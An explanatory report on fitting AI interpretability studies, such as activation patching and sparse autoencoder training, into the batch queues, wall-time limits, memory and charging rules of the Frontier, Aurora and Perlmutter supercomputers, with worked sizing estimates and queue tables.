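# Running interpretability research under the batch queues and wall-time limits of US Department of Energy supercomputers

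## Batch scheduling and interpretability work

The US Department of Energy runs several of the world's largest supercomputers and opens them to researchers from universities, industry and its own laboratories. They share the machines through batch scheduling. Each researcher requests part of a machine for a certain time, the request joins a queue, and a scheduling program starts the work once enough of the machine is free. This suits large scientific calculations, such as simulations of climate or fusion plasmas, which need a lot of hardware at once and little attention while they run.

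Interpretability research studies what happens inside AI models. Much of it consists of runs that last seconds or minutes, and researchers often need the result of one run to choose the next. The models can be far too large for a desktop computer, which is one reason to use a supercomputer.

### The machines

A supercomputer consists of nodes, each a computer with its own processors, memory and graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in a neural network. Facilities measure work in nodes, so a researcher who needs a single GPU on one of the largest machines is usually charged for a full node of six or eight.

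Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, and Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, are leadership machines, which the department reserves for calculations that would not fit elsewhere. They ranked third and fourth in the world in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). The *Frontier User Guide*, from the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF), lists 9,856 nodes for Frontier. *Running Jobs on Aurora*, from the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF), gives a limit of 10,624 nodes for a single job. Oak Ridge also has a newer machine, Lux, which went live in November 2026, as Amir reported in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026).

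Perlmutter, at the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) in Berkeley, California, is the department's general-purpose machine. In the presentation *Balancing Priorities in a Very Fast Moving Field*, Susut (2024) explained that the leadership facilities serve "extreme-scale applications", while NERSC does production computing for a large number of users. NERSC had 10,278 users in fiscal 2023, according to DOE Office of Science's *National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC)*.

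The department divides computing time along the same line. On the leadership machines, 60% goes to INCITE, a program of large multi-year awards, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Accessing ASCR Facilities*. In 2015 INCITE had 56 projects averaging 104 million core-hours each (a core-hour is one processor core for one hour), while NERSC's main program had 634 averaging 3.8 million. Those counts predate all three machines, but the gap of roughly 27 to 1 in average project size gives a fair idea of the kind of user each facility expects. Deslippe (2025), in *NERSC Overview*, says that anyone doing research relevant to the department's Office of Science may apply to NERSC, but must demonstrate a need for what the center uniquely offers. An interpretability project has to make that case before queues become a concern.

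| | Frontier | Aurora | Perlmutter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Oak Ridge | Argonne | NERSC, Berkeley |
| Role | leadership | leadership | general-purpose |
| GPUs per node | 8 | 6 | 4 (on its GPU nodes) |
| Scheduler | Slurm | PBS Professional | Slurm |
| Submit a job | `sbatch` | `qsub` | `sbatch` |
| Look at the queue | `squeue` | `qstat` | `squeue` |
| Cancel a job | `scancel` | `qdel` | `scancel` |

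### One job from request to charge

A batch job is a request for a number of nodes for a stated time. OLCF gives a short sample script for requesting 1,024 nodes on Frontier for one hour. The script copies an input file into place, runs a program across the nodes and copies the output to a shared directory. Researchers write and submit scripts from a login node, a shared computer for editing files and managing work. Heavy calculations do not belong there, and the facility may kill them without warning.

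The request at the top of the script specifies the project whose allocation the job will use, the number of nodes and the wall time, which is the maximum real time the job may run before the scheduler ends it. ALCF's *Running Jobs using PBS* explains that Argonne also requires a list of the file systems the job will use, so that the scheduler can hold the job if one of them is down.

The script can also name a queue class, a set of limits and priorities that applies to the job. Argonne calls this a queue, while the two Slurm sites call it a partition or a "quality of service" (QOS). At NERSC every job joins the same queue, and the class only determines how near the front it enters. NERSC's *QOSes and Charges* compares this to an amusement park where some visitors buy a pass that puts them further up the line for the same ride. A job may also wait much longer than it is allowed to run, just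 as people wait hours for a ride that lasts minutes.

On Frontier, OLCF ranks queued ("pending") jobs by how long they have waited, then adjusts the ranking for the number of nodes each job requests. At Argonne, priority depends on whether the project has time left, how many nodes the job requests, what kind of project it is and how long the job will run, according to ALCF's *Queue and Scheduling Policy*. Larger jobs rank higher, and shorter ones gain priority faster. Waits vary widely. In ALCF's sample listing from November 2022 for Polaris, a smaller machine, one job started almost seven days after it was submitted and another after a little over ten hours.

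When the job's turn comes, the scheduler assigns it nodes and the script begins. ALCF distinguishes between a job, which is the set of nodes a user holds for a while, and a task, which is a single execution of a program on those nodes. One job can contain many tasks, run in sequence or in parallel. This matters for anyone with many small experiments, because the scheduler queues jobs regardless of how many tasks each contains.

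A job ends when its script finishes, something breaks or the wall time runs out. In the last case, the scheduler stops the program wherever it is. Slurm can send a warning signal, for example five minutes ahead, but the user's script has to catch it and save the work.

Then comes the charge. The unit is the node-hour, one node for one hour, and on Frontier the sum is simple:

node-hours = nodes requested × (end time − start time)

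The sample job is charged 1,024 node-hours if it runs for the full hour and 512 if it finishes in half an hour. Jobs are not charged for time in the queue or for requested wall time they don't use. They are charged for idle hardware inside a node. In OLCF's example, a job that holds six nodes for an hour but uses only two processor cores on each is charged six node-hours. Runs that crash on a programming error are also charged. NERSC multiplies the node-hours by a factor for the queue class, and in one class small jobs can share a node and be charged only for their fraction of it. Ten hours on two of a node's four GPUs is therefore charged as five hours.

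These steps hardly depend on whether the scheduler is Slurm or PBS. A researcher who moves from Frontier to Aurora has to learn new commands and rewrite the top of each script, which takes perhaps a day. The policies that facilities program into their schedulers differ more. Argonne, for instance, runs its own priority algorithm within PBS.

### Idle nodes and backfill

A queue that ran jobs strictly in order of arrival would be easy to understand but would waste much of the machine. If 60 nodes of a 100-node machine are busy for another three hours and the next job needs all 100, neither that job nor any behind it can start. The other 40 nodes sit idle, wasting 120 node-hours. On a machine a hundred times larger, the same situation would waste 12,000 node-hours.

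The scheduler uses backfill to fill the idle nodes, looking further down the queue for a smaller, shorter job that fits on them and will finish before the large job can start. A request for 10 nodes for two hours can start at once, but a four-hour request for the same number of nodes has to wait because it would delay the large job by an hour. On an Argonne machine, the owner of a job like the four-hour one sees a message that it "would conflict with reservation or top job".

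The scheduler uses only the requested wall time to determine whether a job fits a gap in the schedule, so an accurate estimate is worth some effort. A ten-minute job submitted with a four-hour request "to be safe" will miss any gap shorter than four hours, even one long enough to run the job many times over.

Backfill suits interpretability work because short runs on a few nodes can fit into the gaps between large jobs and need not wait behind them. But those gaps depend on the large jobs, so a researcher cannot count on one opening at a particular time. The facilities are also ambivalent about backfill. OLCF notes that it makes better use of the machine but encourages people to submit smaller jobs, whereas the department requires a large share of Frontier's use to come from very large ones.

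### A small interpretability experiment

A language model computes its answer in layers. Each layer takes in a long list of numbers for every word of the text, changes them and passes them on. Interpretability researchers study these intermediate numbers, called activations, to try to learn what the model has computed so far.

Suppose a researcher wants to find where a 32-layer model represents which landmark a sentence is about. The researcher runs the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", which the model completes with "Paris", and records the activations at every layer. The model completes a second prompt, "The Colosseum is in the city of", with "Rome". The researcher then reruns the second prompt and, at layer 16, replaces the activations at "Colosseum" with those recorded at "Tower". Changing activations during a run is an intervention, and copying them from one run into another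 is called activation patching. Researchers commonly measure the effect on the output as the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome".

If the answer changes to Paris, the later layers were still getting the landmark from that word, and the researcher tries a later layer, say 24. If it stays Rome, the information had probably moved to other words before layer 16, and the researcher tries layer 8. By halving the range each time, the researcher needs only five patched runs to find the layer where the change happens, provided it happens in one place. On a model of modest size, each run takes about a second, and loading the model into memory takes longer than all five runs together.

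Many researchers would skip the search and patch all 32 layers in a row, because each run takes so little compute. That removes one round of examining a result and choosing the next run, but another round follows immediately. If the effect sits around layer 17, they then need to find out which part of that layer carries it, and whether the same layer matters for rivers and mountains or the wording of the prompt produced the result. They can't script those runs the day before, because which ones are worth doing depends on the first result.

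For a simulation, by contrast, the researcher chooses the grid, starting conditions and number of time steps in advance, and the program then runs for hours without further decisions. OLCF's sample script follows this pattern. It copies input in, runs a program and copies output out.

The difference shows up in the turnaround time, the time from submitting an experiment to seeing its result, with the wait included. If a study takes *n* rounds, and each round has a wait *w*, a run *r* and some time for thought *t*, then the whole study takes

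*T* = *n* × (*w* + *r* + *t*)

With a ten-hour queue wait, like the shorter of the two on Polaris, a 12-hour simulation that needs only one job finishes after 22 hours. The five-step search through the layers, submitted as five separate jobs, takes more than 50 hours, and the model computes for about five seconds of that time.

Some interpretability work requires longer runs. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train to break activations into many features. It turns a list of, say, 4,000 numbers into a much longer one in which almost every entry is zero, then rebuilds the original from it. The training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalizes the use of many features. A single feature may then stand for something a person can name, such as French cities. Training a sparse autoencoder means collecting activations from a very large amount of text and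 then running for hours with settings fixed at the start. This is much closer to running a simulation than to the search above. Researchers return to short, repeated experiments afterwards, when they go through the features and change them one at a time.

### Scheduling or rules

If the queues fit this work badly, the cause may be batch scheduling itself or the rules a particular facility sets. If it is batch scheduling, the wait before every job and the forced stop at the end would get in the way on any shared machine, and a researcher who works in short loops would be better off with their own hardware. The rules cover how large a job must be, how many hours it gets and how many jobs one person may have waiting. They differ between facilities, so a researcher can choose a facility whose rules suit the work or ask for an exception.

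Facility rules may hinder interpretability work more than batch scheduling itself does. Frontier and Perlmutter both run Slurm, yet NERSC allows a job of any size 48 hours in Perlmutter's regular class, while OLCF stops the smallest jobs in Frontier's default class after two hours. Both schedulers can also grant interactive jobs, which give the user a live session on the nodes instead of running a prepared script. In such a session, the search through the layers takes minutes, and the user waits ten hours once instead of five times. Batch scheduling itself therefore requires one wait per session, but the length of that wait and the amount of work that fits within the wall time depend on the facility and the number of nodes the model needs.

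## Sizing the runs of an interpretability study

To choose a queue, a researcher needs to know how many nodes each run takes, how long it lasts, how many runs the study needs, and whether each run depends on the result of the previous one. A job request covers only the nodes and the time. The number of runs and their dependence on each other determine how much time in the queue delays the study, because only independent runs can wait in the queue together.

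The number of nodes usually follows from the size of the model, which has to fit in GPU memory before any experiment can start.

### Fitting the model in memory

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers it learned in training. The memory it needs is

memory = parameters × bytes per parameter + working space

Researchers usually load weights in 16-bit form, which takes two bytes per parameter. Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, so its weights need 810 GB. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives a consistent figure of 1 TB for a model with 530 billion parameters.

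A Frontier node has eight GPUs with 64 GB each, or 512 GB in total, according to OLCF. An Aurora node has six GPUs with 128 GB each, or 768 GB. Perlmutter has two kinds of GPU node, one with 320 GB and a more common one with 160 GB. Dividing the model's 810 GB by these figures and rounding up gives two nodes on Frontier, two on Aurora, and either three of the larger nodes or six of the smaller ones on Perlmutter.

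These are minimums, because a run also needs memory for activations and other working data. Each of Llama 3.1 405B's 126 layers produces 16,384 numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word), which take up 33 KB in 16-bit form. For 32 prompts of 1,000 tokens, recording one layer takes about 1 GB and recording all of them takes 132 GB. Recording every layer would nearly fill the 150 GB that three Perlmutter nodes have left after loading the weights. Two Frontier nodes have 214 GB left, and two Aurora nodes have 726 GB. Experiments that also compute gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each activation, need more memory.

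There are two ways to use fewer nodes. The first is to round the weights to fewer bits. At 8 bits the model takes 405 GB and fits on one Frontier or Aurora node, and at 4 bits it fits on one of Perlmutter's larger nodes. Rounding changes the activations slightly, so any surprising result has to be checked against the original model. The second is to keep some of the weights in the node's ordinary memory (Frontier has another 512 GB per node) and copy them to the GPUs as each layer needs them. This moves about 400 GB on every pass through the model. At the peak rate OLCF lists, 36 GB per second for each GPU, that adds about a second and a half, and probably more in practice. Activation patching needs only one pass per run, so the delay may be acceptable if it halves the number of nodes. Generating a long text takes a pass for every token, so it would be very slow.

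The largest open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is about seven times the size of Llama 3.1 405B. The Chinese company's model card, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3. Moonshot had already called K3 the world's largest open-weight system in July, according to Reuters' *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* (2026).

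In 16-bit form, Kimi K3's weights take 5,600 GB. Eleven Frontier nodes could hold them with only 32 GB to spare across 88 GPUs, so a real experiment would need at least 12. However, Moonshot AI trained K3 to run with 4-bit weights, according to the *Kimi K3* model card, so the 4-bit form is not a degraded copy. It takes about 1,490 GB, including the scaling factors stored with the weights. None of the three machines' GPUs can calculate directly in this format, so software has to expand the weights during the computation.

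| Model and format | Weights | Frontier nodes | Aurora nodes | Perlmutter nodes (320 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 16-bit | 16 GB | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 70 billion, 16-bit | 140 GB | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 16-bit | 810 GB | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 4-bit | 1,490 GB | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 16-bit | 5,600 GB | 11 | 8 | 18 |

Only about 104 billion of Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters are active at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a layer contains many small networks (896 in K3) and each token passes through only a few of them (16). The model does roughly a quarter as much arithmetic per token as Llama 3.1 405B, but all its networks must stay in memory because the next token may need a different 16. A researcher studying such a model therefore needs many nodes but uses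 little of their computing capacity.

Even the largest of these node counts is tiny beside Frontier's 9,856 nodes. No open-weight model needs a leadership machine merely to load.

### Trying things on a loaded model

Early in a study, researchers mostly try prompts and interventions on a model that is already in memory, as in the search for the Eiffel Tower's layer. There may be hundreds of these runs, each taking seconds and depending on the result of the one before.

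Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed such runs to compare NNsight, their software library for interventions, with three other libraries. They used one node with four NVIDIA H100 GPUs and patched activations for a batch of 32 sentences. The sentences came from a standard test of whether a model can identify who receives something. For example, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The ranges below cover all four libraries.

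| Model | Parameters | Loading | Patching 32 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 1.5 billion | 3.1–9.0 s | 0.07–0.21 s |
| Gemma-7B | 8.5 billion | 6.1–21.6 s | 0.21–0.23 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 4.5–20.6 s | 0.33–0.35 s |

Models loaded most slowly in TransformerLens, a popular library that converts each model to a standard format as it loads. Otherwise the choice of library made little difference. Loading took between 13 and 104 times as long as patching, so a script that reloads the model for every batch spends more than 90% of its time loading.

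It is hard to tell from these figures how a model spread over several nodes would behave. In a second test, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that loading time grew nearly in proportion to model size, up to 66 billion parameters. If that trend continued from the Llama-3.1-8B timings, a 405-billion-parameter model would take between 4 and 17 minutes to load. But that model is six times the size of the largest one tested, and it would load under different conditions. Its weights have to reach 16 GPUs in two Frontier nodes, probably from a file system that thousands of other jobs are using, although each node reads only its half. Reading that half from a node's own solid-state drives, at the listed peak of 5.5 GB per second, would take 74 seconds, but the job must first copy the files there.

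Patching would slow down too, because the GPUs have to exchange activations across the network during every run. A researcher planning a study on a very large model would benefit from timing one load and one patched batch on the actual machine before estimating anything else.

### Debugging on a split model

Code that works on a small model often fails once the model spans many GPUs, and finding out why takes a different kind of run. Each layer of Llama 3.1 405B contains 53,248 units called neurons. If the software divides them evenly among 16 GPUs, each GPU holds 3,328. With neurons and positions numbered from zero, neuron 40,000 is then at position 64 on the thirteenth GPU. An experiment meant to switch off that neuron will crash if its code looks up position 40,000 on any GPU. If the code instead switches off position 64 on every GPU, it runs without an error but disables 16 neurons instead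 of one.

The crash is the better of the two outcomes, but it usually ends the program and clears the model from memory, so the next attempt has to load the model again. Debugging runs therefore take minutes, while patching runs take seconds. Like patching runs, they must happen in sequence, because researchers can't fix the second bug until a run exposes it. Twenty ten-minute attempts on two nodes use about seven node-hours. That is little compute, but the attempts can take weeks if each one waits in the queue separately.

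Much of this work can be done at a smaller scale. Splitting an 8-billion-parameter model across the GPUs of one node exposes most indexing mistakes, and a model that size reloads in seconds. PyTorch, the framework most researchers use, can also check an experiment's tensor shapes without running it, and NNsight supports this. That leaves the full-size model for finding errors that occur only between nodes or only when memory is nearly full.

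### Planned runs

A patching sweep runs a list of patches chosen in advance instead of searching step by step. For example, a researcher might patch every layer at ten word positions for 100 pairs of prompts. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so this makes 32,000 patched examples, or 1,000 batches of 32. At 0.35 seconds per batch, the sweep takes about six minutes.

The same sweep on Llama 3.1 405B covers 126 layers in about 3,940 batches. If each batch takes ten seconds, which is a guess, the sweep lasts about 11 hours on two nodes. Because the batches are independent, ten copies of the model on 20 nodes would finish in a little over an hour and use about the same number of node-hours, plus the time to load the extra copies. The researcher can choose a short job on many nodes or a long job on few, depending on the queue.

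Collecting activations to train a sparse autoencoder is the first kind of run that could benefit from a large machine. It involves running a large amount of text through the model once, and a billion tokens is a reasonable amount. A model does roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so Llama 3.1 405B would need about 8 × 10²⁰ operations. If Frontier's GPUs reach 30% of their peak 16-bit speed, the run would take about 490 node-hours, which is ten days on two nodes or five hours on 100 nodes with 50 copies of the model.

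Saving activations also runs into a storage limit. At 33 KB per token, one layer's activations for a billion tokens fill 33 TB. OLCF gives each project a 50 TB shared working area on Frontier's file system and deletes files after 90 days. That area has room for only one layer's activations, and all 126 layers would take more than 4,000 TB. Researchers can avoid saving the activations by training on them as the model produces them, but then the model has to stay loaded throughout the training, and a second training run has to compute the activations again.

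The memory rule also applies to training sparse autoencoders, but training takes more bytes per parameter, commonly about 16, because the program stores gradients and running averages along with the weights. An autoencoder that turns 16,384 activations into 131,072 features has 4.3 billion parameters and needs 69 GB, so it has to be split across two of Frontier's GPUs. With a million features it needs 550 GB, more than the GPU memory of a whole Frontier node. At the same 30% of peak speed, training the smaller one on a billion tokens takes around 16 hours on one node. Researchers typically train several, varying the layer, the number of features or the penalty for using many features at once.

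### Whether "many short runs" describes the field

The TransformerLens tutorial names "extremely short feedback loops" as one of the pleasures of interpretability research compared with ordinary machine learning, and it describes the library's purpose as keeping the gap between an idea and its result as small as possible. Neel Nanda's guide *How I think about my research process* (2025), based on supervising more than 20 papers, also describes interpretability as a science with short feedback loops.

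Nanda also created TransformerLens, however, so the guide and the library both reflect one influential researcher's view. The guide divides a project into exploring, then understanding, then distilling the results for others. The loops are tightest during exploration, when the researcher does not yet know what to look for. Understanding means testing particular hypotheses, and a planned sweep over many prompts often works better for that, because a result from one pair of sentences about Paris and Rome is weak evidence.

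The wait for results is also short partly because the models are small. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues looked at the largest open-weight model in each of 184 interpretability papers. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that score below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets 25%. Much better open models were available by then. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspect that the difficulty of running large models holds researchers back, which is plausible, though they were also presenting a service meant to remove that difficulty. An equally simple explanation is that researchers prefer models that answer in a third of a second. The survey dates from 2024 and counted models rather than runs, so it doesn't show how researchers spend their time. It suggests that most interpretability work published by then would have fitted on a single node of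 any of the three machines.

Some projects consist almost entirely of planned runs. Gemma Scope, released by Google DeepMind in 2024, is a collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders covering every layer of two language models and some layers of a third. To make it, Google DeepMind stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, about 450 times the 50 TB that a Frontier project gets.

So the description fits part of the field, and the size of that part depends on whether one counts runs or node-hours. The plan below uses the estimates above for a hypothetical study of Llama 3.1 405B on Frontier. It assumes three four-hour exploratory sessions, with a new run every two or three minutes.

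| Kind of run | Nodes | Time per run | Runs | Each depends on the last? | Node-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trying prompts and interventions | 2 | seconds | 300 | yes | 24 |
| Debugging on the split model | 2 | 10 min | 20 | yes | 7 |
| Patching sweep | 2 | 11 h | 1 | no | 22 |
| Collecting activations | 100 | 5 h | 1 | no | 490 |
| Training sparse autoencoders | 1 | 16 h | 6 | no | 96 |

Exploration and debugging make up 98% of the runs but 5% of the node-hours. An allocation committee would see a study that spends most of its node-hours on a 100-node job, while the researcher would mainly experience a long series of small runs, each depending on the result of the previous one.

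Without the sparse autoencoders and the activations to train them on, the study needs only 53 node-hours, more than half of them for exploration and debugging. The GPUs are mostly idle during exploratory sessions because the researcher is reading and thinking while the model stays in memory. If each run takes five seconds, a four-hour session with 100 runs contains about eight minutes of computing. Sharing one loaded model among several researchers would use that idle time, as in the remote service that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built.

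Some of the planned runs are also hard to fit within the queue limits. Activation collection and the sweep can each use as many nodes as the researcher can get, but training one of the smaller autoencoders takes 16 hours on a single node, far longer than the two-hour limit for the smallest jobs in Frontier's default class.

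## Choosing a queue: limits on nodes, hours and jobs

The wall-time limit of Frontier's default class is too short for the 16-hour autoencoder training, but another class on the machine would accept it. A job can fit easily in one class, need splitting in another, and have no suitable class on a different machine.

Facilities sometimes change their limits on nodes, hours and jobs, so each table below is dated. The tables omit queue classes for interactive sessions and those that charge extra for higher priority, because they mainly affect how long a job waits.

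### Frontier

These were OLCF's limits for Frontier on 5 June 2026:

| Class | Nodes | Longest run | Jobs per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| batch (default) | 1–91 | 2 h | 4 eligible to run |
| batch | 92–183 | 6 h | same 4 |
| batch | 184–9,472 | 12 h | same 4 |
| extended | 1–64 | 24 h | 1 running, 1 eligible |
| debug | no separate limit | 2 h | 1 in any state |

OLCF has posted four Frontier updates since then, the latest on 10 November. All four match notices about software, such as new default modules. A change to the queues might not appear in the list of updates, so the policy is worth rereading before planning a large study.

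In the batch partition, the maximum run time rises in steps with the number of nodes. A job on 91 nodes may run for two hours, and a job on 92 may run for six. A four-hour job that needs 80 nodes exceeds the two-hour limit, but the researcher can request 92 nodes and use 368 node-hours instead of 320. The 12 extra nodes can hold more copies of the model. Requesting 92 nodes makes no sense for a small job, such as one that needs only two nodes for four hours, or 8 node-hours.

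Small jobs probably have a short wall-time limit because OLCF must give much of Frontier to very large jobs. If a thousand single-node jobs could each run for days, they could delay a 9,000-node job for days.

The extended partition is for smaller jobs that need more time. It can run the 16-hour training and the four-hour, two-node exploratory sessions in the study plan. However, each user may have only one job running there, so six 16-hour trainings submitted separately would take at least four days. Combining them into one six-node job lets them run at the same time. Jobs of 65 to 91 nodes are too large for the extended partition and are limited to two hours in the batch partition.

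"Eligible to run" means that a job's waiting time counts toward its priority. If a user submits ten batch jobs, OLCF lets four of them gain priority and holds the other six until places open. A user may have at most 100 jobs queued across all partitions, and the scheduler rejects any more at submission. The researcher therefore could not queue all 300 exploratory runs in the study plan at once as separate jobs. When a limit on running jobs holds a job back, `squeue` shows the reason code `AssocMaxJobsLimit`.

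The debug class moves a job ahead of others of its size, but OLCF forbids using it for production work or for chaining, which means submitting a series of jobs that each start when the previous one ends. Finding out why an experiment crashes on a split model clearly qualifies as debugging. Searching for the layer where a model represents the Eiffel Tower may not, because the code already works and the result could end up in a paper. A cautious researcher would run the search in another class or ask OLCF first.

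### Aurora

These were ALCF's limits for Aurora on 2 August 2026:

| Queue | Nodes | Longest run | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| debug | 1–2 | 1 h | 1 per user |
| debug-scaling | 2–256 | 1 h | 1 per user |
| capacity | 1–16 | 7 days | 2 running per user, 5 including queued |
| prod (small) | 256–1,024 | 12 h | 10 running or gaining priority per project |
| prod (medium) | 1,025–1,999 | 18 h | same rule |
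| prod (large) | 2,000–10,624 | 24 h | same rule |

Researchers submit large jobs to `prod`, and the scheduler sends each one to the small, medium or large queue according to its size. The limit of ten jobs per project also applies to the other queues, so colleagues on the same project have to share it.

A 16-node job can run for up to 168 hours, but a job of 17 to 255 nodes can run for only one hour at a time, in the debug-scaling queue. The only exception is a visualization queue that allows up to 32 nodes for eight hours, which ALCF opens only by request.

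The gap appears fairly recent. In 2025 Aurora had a production queue called prod-tiny for jobs of 1 to 512 nodes. ALCF kept that range in place through 30 September 2025 and promised a review, according to its notice *Minimum Node Size Extended for Aurora Tiny Queues*. Aurora no longer has a prod-tiny queue.

The capacity queue may be a partial replacement. The name would fit, since "capacity" in supercomputing usually refers to running many modest jobs, as opposed to "capability", which refers to running one job that needs much of the machine. But neither the prod-tiny notice nor the notices of two later changes to the larger queues mention the capacity queue, so it is unclear when and why ALCF added it.

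Those two changes concern the boundary between medium and large jobs. ALCF's undated *Changes to Aurora Queue Policy* opened the large queue to all users and set its minimum at 1,920 nodes. ALCF's *Minimum Job Size of Aurora Large Queues to Increase June 19* then raised the minimum to 2,000 in June 2026. A 1,950-node job now counts as medium and may run for 18 hours instead of 24. Few interpretability jobs come near that size, but the new minimum could cause a script that worked in spring to fail in summer.

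For interpretability work, the capacity queue is the most useful part of Aurora. Sixteen nodes can hold two copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro in 16-bit form, and a week is long enough to train almost any autoencoder. The six 16-hour training runs would go two at a time and take two days, not counting the wait for nodes.

However, ALCF caps the queue at 512 nodes across all jobs, about 5% of the machine. Sixteen users with two full-size jobs each could fill it for a week.

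### Perlmutter

These were NERSC's limits for Perlmutter's GPU nodes on 25 June 2026:

| Class | Nodes | Longest run | Jobs running / submitted | Charge per node-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| regular | no limit | 48 h | no limit / 5,000 | 1 |
| shared | up to half a node | 48 h | no limit / 5,000 | 1, for the fraction used |
| debug (default) | 1–8 | 30 min | 2 / 5 | 1 |
| preempt | 1–128 | 48 h, at risk after 2 h | no limit / 5,000 | 1 for 2 h, then 0.25 |
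| debug_preempt | 1–2 | 30 min, at risk after 5 min | 2 / 5 | 0.25 |

NERSC encourages large jobs by charging half the usual rate for regular GPU jobs on 128 nodes or more, rather than by giving them a longer time limit. All six autoencoder trainings could run at once and finish in 16 hours if enough nodes were free.

The shared class suits the many interpretability studies that use small models. A job in this class may request one or two GPUs, each with 16 processor cores and 64 GB of ordinary memory. One GPU is enough for an 8-billion-parameter model.

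In the preempt class, NERSC may stop a job at any time after two hours to make room for another. A job submitted with the `--requeue` option can return to the queue automatically, but it only picks up where it left off if the program has saved its progress. Jobs in this class must request at least two hours, and NERSC charges for two hours even if they finish sooner.

By default, a job goes to the debug class, which has a 30-minute limit. A job that requests GPU nodes without specifying the memory size may get nodes with less GPU memory. A three-node job for Llama 3.1 405B therefore needs the constraint `gpu&hbm80g`, or it may run out of memory while loading. Jobs with that constraint may use up to 256 nodes.

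NERSC's *Choosing a QOS for Your Job* is a flowchart for picking a class. For a batch job, a researcher first checks whether the job is a short test, then whether it needs less than a full node, and then whether it can tolerate being stopped. Jobs that meet none of these conditions go in the regular class. Apart from the limits on debug and preempt, the researcher can mostly ignore the number of nodes, which almost entirely determines the choice of class on the other two machines.

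### Placing three jobs

Three jobs based on the study plan show how the limits work in practice.

The first job is a half-hour debugging run on two nodes. The second trains a sparse autoencoder on eight nodes for 36 hours. By the earlier estimates, Frontier could train the million-feature version on a little over two billion tokens on those nodes in that time. The third is a patching sweep on 64 nodes for ten hours. If each batch again takes ten seconds, 32 copies of Llama 3.1 405B would cover about 2,900 pairs of prompts.

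The comparison uses the same number of nodes and hours on every machine, although the nodes differ in speed and memory.

| Job | Frontier | Aurora | Perlmutter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging, 2 nodes for 30 min | fits in debug | fits in debug | fits in debug, with no time to spare |
| Autoencoder training, 8 nodes for 36 h | two jobs in extended | fits in capacity | fits in regular or preempt |
| Patching sweep, 64 nodes for 10 h | fits in extended | no suitable queue | fits in regular or preempt |

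The debugging run fits within the limits on every machine, but the time left after loading the model varies. If a very large model takes 17 minutes to load, the high end of the earlier estimate, Perlmutter's debug class leaves 13 minutes for work, Aurora's leaves 43 minutes and Frontier's leaves an hour and 43 minutes. NERSC charges a quarter of the debug rate for Perlmutter's debug_preempt class, but it could stop the job before the model finishes loading. That class also allows only two nodes, too few for Llama 3.1 405B in 16-bit form.

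A limit of one job at a time does little harm here, since each attempt depends on the result of the last, but it does prevent a researcher from testing two possible fixes at once.

The autoencoder training needs 288 node-hours, and Frontier is the only one of the three machines that can't run it in a single job. The researcher can split it into a 24-hour job and a 12-hour job in the extended partition, provided the program saves its progress at the end of the first. OLCF allows each user only one running job there, so the second job can't start before the first ends, but it can gain priority while the first runs. In the batch partition, the same training would take 18 two-hour jobs.

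Using more nodes is not a reliable way around the limit. If training sped up in proportion to the number of nodes, 92 nodes would finish in a little over three hours, well within batch's six-hour limit. But the nodes have to combine their updates after every training step, so each additional node helps less. Giving each node more text per step can keep it busy, but that changes the training and may change the autoencoder it produces.

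On Perlmutter, the choice between regular and preempt depends mostly on the charge. Regular charges 288 node-hours for the 36-hour job. Preempt charges 16 for the first two hours and 68 for the remaining 34, or 84 in total if nothing interrupts the job. Even if interruptions made the job repeat half its work, preempt would probably charge less. One of NERSC's worked examples applies the preempt discount from the first minute, contrary to NERSC's stated rule, so it would be sensible to check the charge on a short job first.

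The sweep fits Frontier's extended partition, using all 64 nodes the partition allows. On Perlmutter it runs as a regular job, and the charge is 640 node-hours. Running it on 128 nodes for five hours qualifies it for the large-job discount, which halves the charge to 320 node-hours. In the preempt class, the charge for the 64-node job would be 256 node-hours, again assuming no interruptions.

On Aurora, 64 nodes falls in the gap. The batches in a sweep are independent, however, so the researcher can change the shape of the job:

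| Nodes per job | Queue | Jobs | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | debug-scaling | 11–14, one at a time | 11–14 h |
| 16 | capacity | 1 | 40 h |
| 16 | capacity | 2, side by side | 20 h |
| 256 | prod | 1 | 2.5 h |

The first option is the worst. Every job has to reload the model, which could take 4 to 17 minutes of its hour, and the researcher can't submit the next job until the previous one has ended.

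The 256-node job gives the fastest result once it starts, but it has to load 128 copies of the model, about 104 TB of weights, which alone would take 17 to 73 node-hours. A single 16-node job uses at most five node-hours for loading, so it is the better choice if the result can wait two days. Queue time could easily change which job finishes first.

A job whose nodes must work together is harder to adapt to the queue limits. If training an autoencoder needed 64 nodes for ten hours, Aurora could run it only in hour-long pieces, or on 16 nodes for perhaps 40 hours. Those 16 nodes would usually have enough memory, with about 12 TB of GPU memory in total. For most interpretability work, then, these limits delay results but do not prevent them.

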